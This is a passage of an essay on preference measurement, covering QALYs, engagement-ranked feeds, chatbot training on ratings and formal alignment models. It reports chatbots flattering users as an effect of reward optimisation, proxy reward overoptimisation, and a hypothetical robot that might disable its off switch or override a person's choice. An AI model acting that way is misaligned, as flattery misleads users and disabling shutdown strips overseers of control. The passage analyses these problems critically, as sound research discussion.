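Since 2024, *Value assessment methods* (2024), a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, has forbidden organisations that receive federal health funding to deny care using any measure "that discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The wording covers treatments that extend disabled people's lives, but not treatments that improve their quality of life. AAFA (2023), a charity for people with asthma and allergies, had asked for the rule to cover both, as it thinks the Affordable Care Act already does.

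England still uses QALYs openly. NICE normally recommends a medicine if an extra QALY costs less than £25,000 to £35,000. The government sets this threshold range, and raised it from £20,000–£30,000. *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2025) links the increase to trade negotiations. NICE's committees can depart from simply maximising QALYs by multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when an illness is severe, and by accepting £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases.

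NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt new public values for states of health, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) by the ABPI, which represents drug companies. Researchers had already applied the new values to 39 past decisions and found that the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For medicines that relieve other illnesses without lengthening life, it rose by a median of 59%. A migraine drug's cost per QALY would rise from £24,000 to about £38,000, which is over the threshold, although patients' migraines would be as bad as before. NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

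The best defence of QALYs is that refusing to count them doesn't make a budget any bigger. DiPrete and Coffman point out that states which don't rank treatments still ration care, by leaving people uninsured or by paying doctors too little to treat them. Newspapers reported on the boy who needed a transplant, but not on each uninsured woman who went without prenatal care. Counting QALYs also shows who loses when a health service spends more on new drugs. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing services. If so, when the NHS pays £35,000 for a QALY from a new drug, other patients lose more than one QALY, unless the government provides extra money.

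This strongly supports measuring costs and benefits and publishing the results, but it gives less support for always following the measure, because a committee can publish its QALY figures along with its reasons for departing from them.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

A social media company can't show every post to every user, so it predicts how likely each user is to like, share or answer a post, and puts the posts with the highest scores first. In 2023 Twitter published some of its weights. The invented chances below show how they work:

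| | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Insulting political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a repost | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 13.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of a report for abuse | −369 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Score | | 0.245 | 0.486 |

The insulting post ranks above the photo, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo and the company has subtracted a lot from the post's score for possible abuse. Twitter's engineers chose the weights. A user who replied because she was furious was in effect asking for more posts of the same kind.

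Companies can change such weights quickly. Facebook once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that when the company cut the weight to zero, people saw less misinformation and used Facebook as much as before.

Better weights may not be enough if people's impulses differ from what they want on reflection. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In a simplified version, a woman opens an app with five good posts for her, followed by worthless ones. Each post takes a minute she could have spent on something worth 1 to her. A good post is worth 3, so she gains 2 from each. She means to stop after the fifth, but after every post there is some chance that she continues to the next on impulse.

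| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average posts seen | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 24 | −9 |

As the designers make the app harder to put down, the company sees her visits getting longer and assumes she likes it more. In the last row, she would be better off never opening it. If she realises this, she quits and her use drops from 14 posts to none, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call going "cold turkey".

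The company could also have lengthened her visits by finding better posts. With 13 good ones and a 50% chance of being carried on, she would again see 14 on average, but the visit would be worth 25 to her instead of 1. The company can't use data on how long she stays to distinguish between these two apps. Her case resembles that of Ruth in Section 5, whose payday spending didn't show that she hated her craving.

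Even a decision to keep using an app may not show that people are glad it exists, because they may stay only to avoid missing out on what others are doing there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that American students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok on their own for four weeks, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up.

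Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023 they asked 806 Twitter users to rate posts from their own engagement-ranked feeds and posts they would have seen if Twitter had shown the newest first. Of the political posts, 62% in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feeds, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users liked the ranked posts slightly more overall, but liked the ranked political posts less than the newest-first ones. Reranking the posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, but may also have shown users more content from their own side.

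So engagement had some use as a measure, and asking people had a drawback too. It is also hard to show that ranked feeds change people's politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. European Union law now requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

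### How ratings become a reward score

Chatbot companies measure approval more directly. They use the training on human feedback mentioned in Section 1, in which people pick the better of two answers. From many such choices, engineers train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score. They adjust it until the gaps between scores match people's choices, usually with Section 1's formula for unreliable choice, which for two answers and a β of 1 becomes:

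P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Suppose people ask for opinions on their business plans, and raters pick a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.4 more. In the last step, the engineers train the chatbot to write answers with higher scores, while penalising it for drifting too far from how it wrote before. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best balance is:

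new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(score gap / λ)

For a chatbot that originally flattered half the time, the results are:

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The scores are the same in every row. When the penalty is weak, a modest majority for flattery produces flattery almost every time, and the 40% who preferred a frank answer hardly ever get one. A single score for each answer also leaves out what the person wants it for. A man may be glad of some praise after a bad day and still want the truth before he invests his savings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that training of this kind assumes preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and of other people.

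### Flattery and handing over judgement

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version praised bad ideas, and OpenAI said the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

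The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and trusted these results over the testers' impressions. It later added tests for flattery and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release.

Other chatbots flatter people too. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted them more and were more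 willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trained on these ratings would make its chatbot worse for users' relationships.

Some users go further and let a chatbot judge for them. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, half of them at Anthropic, published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could seriously undermine a person's own judgement:

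| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| The user's value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions, compared with their own values | About 1 in 6,000 |

In some conversations, people asked Claude to decide who was right in their relationships, or sent their partner messages it had written, word for word, and later regretted it. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what users did afterwards. The rates are low, but they matter for a product with many millions of users.

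Users rated conversations with this potential more positively than other conversations. Ratings dropped below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values or adopted the chatbot's judgements as their own. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Asking users again later would therefore catch some of the harm, but not when the conversation had also changed the beliefs they would use to judge it.

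The evidence about ordinary office work is weaker. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and found in 2025 that those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the tasks they gave it. The survey relied on self-reports, and easy tasks might explain both the confidence and the reduced critical thinking.

### Better measures, gentler maximising and having a say

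In both cases the measure was wrong, and improving it could have prevented the harm without giving up on measurement. Oregon could have made its survey less prejudiced by asking people who lived with each disability, and Twitter could have counted a furious reply as a bad sign.

Flattery is partly a problem of this kind, because a thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time. But the invented chatbots that flattered 60% and 98% of the time used the same scores, and differed only in the pressure to raise them. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested the effect of this pressure in 2022. They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then selected or trained a chatbot's answers to score well with the imitations. By the original model's standard, the answers improved at first and then got worse, while their scores from the imitations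 kept rising. The decline came later when the imitations were larger and trained on more data. A better measure therefore helps, but one that is good enough for comparing ordinary answers can still fail when a program searches hard for the highest score.

Oregon's first formula was arguably the crudest of these measures, but it did little harm because the commissioners read the ranking, saw where it placed dental caps, and rejected it before any patient lost treatment. Nobody at a social media company can read every user's feed that way. OpenAI's testers noticed something was wrong with the update, but the company released it anyway.

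Even an accurate measure, applied with restraint, can leave people with no say. Oregon's planners expected the list to set a minimum for everybody in the state, but the state used it only for people on public insurance. The philosopher Norman Daniels noted in 1991 that most of those who came to the public meetings about it were well-off graduates, and many were health workers, so they were largely ranking treatments for other people. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) list removing people's options, acting without their consent and bypassing their reason among the things that can make influence wrong, and add that reducing someone's agency may be wrong even if it leaves that person better off. But people also give up some control willingly, for example when they follow a recipe, so whether losing control is wrong depends a good deal on whether they agreed to it and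 can stop.

By that standard, patients on Oregon's Medicaid were in the worst position, since most could not afford other insurance. Twitter's users could leave, though they might have lost touch with friends. ChatGPT's users could also leave, and their thumbs-up clicks helped to shape the model. But clicking gave them very limited say, because they couldn't explain their reasons and few can have known that their clicks would encourage more flattery.

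The nurses' program from Section 1 could have all three faults. The health service could correct a wrong measure by letting each nurse check her own scores, and could limit the damage from hard maximising by ignoring small differences between posts. Neither change would let a nurse refuse a post, and a right to appeal would help little if the appeal could only check the program's arithmetic. Oregon's patients have had a similar problem. With some exceptions, the state could refuse a treatment it accepted as medically necessary because the treatment was below the funding line, whatever the patient's own need. From January the state will have to decide whether the patient needs the treatment, and she and her doctor can argue that she does.

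## Formal models that leave the objective uncertain, plural or open to revision

In the Section 9 cases, designers chose a score in advance and then an institution or a program tried to raise it. Some AI researchers blame the fixed score rather than the mathematics, and have built models in which the machine is unsure of the objective, the objective can change, or there is more than one objective.

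### Asking before acting

Russell wants machines to pursue people's objectives without ever being certain what those objectives are. He describes this as an "assistance game" between a person and a robot, in which the robot must bring about what the person wants but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each set of wants the person might have, then revises these probabilities based on the person's choices, requests, orders and even failures to act.

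Suppose the health service's program estimates a 60% chance that moving a nurse to another city would be worth +40 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −60. Leaving her where she is counts as 0.

| | She would like it (60%) | She would hate it (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move her without asking | 40 | −60 | 0 |
| Leave her where she is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the move and let her decide | 40 | 0 | 24 |

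If she knows what she wants, she accepts the good move and refuses the bad one, so asking is worth (0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × 0) = 24. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result. A robot that serves a perfectly rational person never loses by letting her switch it off, and it gains if it thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly for her. Her refusal is useful because, unlike a random power cut, it is evidence about what she wants.

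The sum changes if she makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the move is good or bad for her:

value of asking = 24 × (1 − *e*) − 24 × *e* = 24 − 48*e*

If she is wrong a quarter of the time, asking is still worth 12, which is better than 0. But suppose the program has years of data on her and is 95% sure that she would like the move. Moving her without asking is now worth (0.95 × 40) − (0.05 × 60) = 35, while asking is worth 38 − 41*e*, where *e* is the fraction of the time she is wrong. If she is wrong more than about 7% of the time, the program does better by moving her without asking.

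Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to nursery in a self-driving car. That is surely right, but in their model the toddler differs from the nurse only in how often each is wrong and how certain the machine is. The program consults the nurse because she has information it needs, so she no longer has a say once it has enough information from elsewhere.

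A designer could keep the robot asking by making it more uncertain about what the person wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. They also point out that in their model the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether its plan was good.

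### Not knowing a want and not having one

In an assistance game, the objective is in the person rather than the machine, but there is still an objective to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person acts at least roughly according to a utility function. Russell defines our objectives as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, and says they "are in us, and not in the machines". He allows for people who don't know their own preferences, but not knowing a preference is different from having no settled preference.

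The young man in Section 2 didn't prefer the army to the church or the church to the army, and it took two utility functions to describe him. A program that gave each function a 50% chance of being his true one would average them. The army would score 50, the church 50 and the army with a $500 raise 51, so the program would choose the army with the raise. It would be wrongly treating a gap in his preferences as uncertainty about what they are. Asking him wouldn't produce a gain like the nurse's 24, because he has no answer to give.

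### Working backwards from choices

To learn what someone wants, a program needs a theory of how wants lead to choices. The usual one is Section 1's formula for unreliable choice, P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *c*). Forecasters use it to calculate the probabilities of choices from their utilities, but a program that is learning what a nurse wants works backwards from her choices to her utilities. Suppose the program starts by assigning equal probability to staying being 6 points better for her than moving and to it being 6 points worse, and that β is 0.1. Each time she chooses to stay, the odds that staying is better are multiplied by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. After four such choices the odds are 11 to 1, a probability of 92%.

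This works if her mistakes are random slips. If she would be happier in the new city but can't face the paperwork, she will make the same mistake all four times and the program will assign 92% probability to a false conclusion. In a similar example from Russell, a machine that assumed chess players were perfectly rational would infer that someone who blundered had wanted to lose.

The formula can also mispredict choices when options are nearly identical. Suppose a nurse is equally likely to stay where she is or take a post at a city hospital. If the hospital advertises a second, identical post, the formula assigns each of the three options a one-third probability. The predicted chance that she leaves rises from 50% to 67%, although the second post offers her nothing new.

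A designer could try to include people's errors in the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two ways to do this, which are to build in a list of known biases or to have the program learn a person's biases along with their wants. The list may leave out something important. The second way runs into a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all her errors. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Here are three accounts of a nurse who has refused every distant post:

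| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful program would do |
|---|---|---|
| To stay near home | Sensibly | Leave her where she is |
| To move away | Always picks what she wants least | Move her |
| Nothing in particular | Refuses out of habit | Either |

The second account is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it adds hardly anything to that length. The very simplest accounts are also useless, such as the one on which she wants nothing and just does what she does. A realistic description of a person's biases is longer. This part of their argument isn't a strict proof, because the length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in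 which the right account was the shortest, but they would need to know the right account already.

More observation wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking her isn't enough by itself, because her answers are behaviour too, and the program has to assume that she is mostly honest and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and point out that people must share many of them, because we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

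So we can tell that the nurse isn't systematically defeating herself, but not from her record alone. A health service that built such a program would have to write its assumptions down. It might, for example, treat regret the next morning as a sign of a mistake, though Ruth's friend in Section 5 persuaded her that her regret about gambling was itself the mistake.

### When the machine can change the wants

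Russell lists changing preferences among the unsolved problems of his approach. A machine could gradually mould people's wants until they were easier to satisfy. It is also unclear whether a machine should act on a person's preferences in 2022, their preferences in 2035 or some average of the two.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, made these problems precise. Their model has a different reward function for each state of mind a person could be in, which they write as θ, and the machine's actions can move the person from one state to another. The total score for a series of steps is then

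R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step)

and the designer has to decide which θ judges each step.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them. Suppose each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time. The first exposure scores −100, because he is not yet a believer, and each later one scores +100. The system then does best by converting him whenever it has three or more steps.

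Another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek whose great ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose wants should count, and each of them goes wrong somewhere:

| Whose wants judge each step | Where the rule goes wrong |
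|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one; Derek is stuck as an unhappy poet |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone's wants improve beyond that; Derek still becomes a poet |
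| The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how the wants develop | The system can often do nothing at all |
| The person's at that moment, looking only one step ahead | The system serves clickbait and loses the person's trust |
| One specially chosen set | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it, as with Derek |
| All of them: no possible version of the person may do worse than with no system | For Bob, the system can only do nothing |

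Ranking feeds by engagement resembles the first rule. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second, which may be one reason for the flattery described in Section 9.

We can't tell from the scores alone that the unconverted Bob should be the judge, even if it seems obvious. If the system instead offered slow movements of symphonies to a listener who is bored by them now but would come to love them, every score could be the same, and many of us would be glad that the system persisted. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right rule may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. Their reward functions also can't directly evaluate the change from one state of mind to another, which is the kind of judgement Ruth made when she distinguished her friend's advice from the casino's advertising.

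One bad case per rule doesn't show that the rules usually fail, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples. But they also assumed that the designer knows exactly what the person would want in each state of mind and what would cause each change, so better data wouldn't remove the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

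### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that most AI systems should meet the standards of their social role, such as that of an assistant, instead of targeting preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider learning a reward function suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

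For the nurses' program, one such standard could be the rule from Section 7 that it may not move a nurse without her consent. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, the program would have to follow the rule even if it were 99% sure that she would like the move.

Part of this approach can be made formal. An ordinary reward function scores one step at a time, so a nurse's arrival in the new city gets the same score whether or not she agreed beforehand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using logics that can express conditions on the order of events. They also suggest representing incomplete preferences with several utilities or a range of utilities instead of a single number. The approach leaves the content of the standards to negotiation, in which nurses may have less power than the managers who buy the software.

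A role may also leave hard cases open. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her some. A good human assistant might reasonably refuse or order the food, depending on how well they knew her and how serious her health problems were.

### Richer descriptions of values

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences mix values up with addictions, passing fads and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships has the same ranking whether the motive is ambition or fear of what others will say. Filtering out the distorted preferences requires a judgement from outside the ranking, as Harsanyi's exclusions did in Section 7.

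Writing values down in ordinary language, as some AI companies do, has a different weakness, which is that the words can be ambiguous. Suppose a student asks a chatbot instructed to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't specify which to choose.

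Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. A designer might accept only criteria that are part of living well, and exclude those that are only a means to something else, such as getting rich. Or the designer might require a reason why a new value improves on an old one, such as that it corrects something the old one overlooked.

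Moral Graph Elicitation is an existing method in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what people would pay attention to in choosing their words, instead of asking which advice they prefer or collecting slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". The method draws on the work of Ruth Chang and Charles Taylor. Because it records some of the considerations behind a choice, it comes closer than a ranking does to what Taylor called strong evaluation.

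This proposal formalises the structure of a value and leaves people to supply the values themselves, but the structure isn't neutral. Edelman and colleagues note that a phrase like "Abolish the Police" can be a badge of loyalty or shorthand for a worked-out position on public safety. A filter that removes slogans could also remove the position, so whoever designs the filter influences which views are included. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

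### Limits on how a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that thick models describe what good values would look like without giving a way to train or control a system. They start from the idea that people partly construct their preferences by interacting with the world, so any system that people use a lot will help to shape what they want. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from passing urges through practical goals to identity and lasting values. Their model tracks how these preferences, the person's beliefs and the outside world change together, depending on what the AI does and how its designers present the choices. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

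- *Inner coherence*: it must not create too much conflict between the layers, for example by feeding an urge that undermines a commitment.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person, looking back at the end, must not object too strongly to what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences must not end up too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as little or no intervention.
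- *Epistemic integrity*: it must not worsen factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it must keep the person's options open.

The limits partly make up for one another's gaps. Reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect Bob, who would be a contented believer by the end, but epistemic integrity would if the conspiracy theories were false. A nurse whom the program moved against her will, and who has since come to like the new city, is harder to protect. She has no false beliefs and no longer objects, so her protection may depend on bounded influence. The program has changed her a great deal if the baseline is the life she would have had at home, but it may hardly have changed her preferences if the baseline is a nurse who moved by choice.

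Bounded influence also has problems as a formula. One part of it, which Kanwal and Tran present as a limit on the speed of change, caps the distance from the baseline at each moment. With a cap of 10 points, a system could shift someone by 9 overnight but not by 11 over ten years. The formula also measures distance between average preferences, so a feed that was equally likely to push a user 20 points to the left or to the right would count as having no influence.

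Those faults are probably fixable. The larger gap, which Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, is that they leave open the baseline, the tolerances and how to measure distance. They say that these choices involve moral commitments as well as facts, and that a baseline of no intervention is bad when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose making the protection of human agency a goal separate from giving people what they want. Otherwise, they argue, a system rewarded for fulfilling people's intentions will tend to reshape those intentions and narrow people's options. In their simulations, AI agents drastically changed people's goals even when the agents' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They also warn that people can feel in control when they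 aren't, so a survey might not detect a loss of agency.

They conclude that AI systems will increasingly have to judge what preserves human agency, because people won't be able to predict the effects of very capable machines. That is an uncomfortable way to protect people's control over their lives. A system might also confuse agency with the number of options a person has. When the nurse promises her father that she will stay, she deliberately gives up several options, and a program that tried to keep them open would work against her decision.

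### Whether machines should reason about ends

In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a hostile *Nature* review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Leslie (2019) objects to the view of intelligence behind these models, calling it "blinkered" to reduce intelligence to finding effective means to a given objective. Leslie sees no intelligence in Russell's examples of machines going wrong, such as a household robot that cooks the family cat to feed a hungry child, or a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster.

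This objection only partly applies to Russell's proposal, because the robot with the cat illustrates the fixed-objective design he wants to replace. Such a machine would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it intelligent. But Leslie's complaint about means and ends is harder to answer. The nurse deciding about her father is working out what to aim at, and Russell's theory doesn't easily account for that. He admits that it is hard to explain how people could rationally change their preferences, since the change makes their future selves less likely to do what they want now. By that reasoning, it is puzzling that someone would take a course to learn to love classical music.

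Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think Russell was right to give up fixed objectives but should have gone further. The machines Russell proposes try to learn what people want, but people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. Wright and Sparks argue that a machine should also be able to judge which ends there is good reason to pursue. They think this would explain better than Russell does why a machine should be uncertain, because it would be unsure what is worth doing as well as what people want.

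Russell could reply that he already lists the preferences of evil people as a problem to solve. The greater worry is that a machine that judges ends might act on its judgement. If the program decided that the nurse owed her father less than she thought, it could move her and judge that it had done right. The danger is much smaller if the program can only give her its reasons, as her brother might, and leave the decision to her. Wright and Sparks don't ask for machines with full moral autonomy, but a machine that can assess people's ends still needs a rule for what to do when it disagrees with those people.

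Defenders of formal models can also reply that any system acting for people needs some criterion for choosing what to do. Carroll and colleagues' comparison supports this reply, since even a system that does nothing whenever a person's possible selves disagree follows a rule that somebody chose. Human assistants also have criteria, though they may not be able to state them.

This is a good reason to think that someone must still decide how a machine should behave, even if it has no utility function. But it doesn't show that the criterion has to be a score for how well the nurse's life is going. "Tell her what the job is like, then do what she decides" is also a criterion, and a programmer could implement it without putting a number on how much she loves her father. Somebody would still have to decide how the program describes the job and what it should do if she is too ill to answer.
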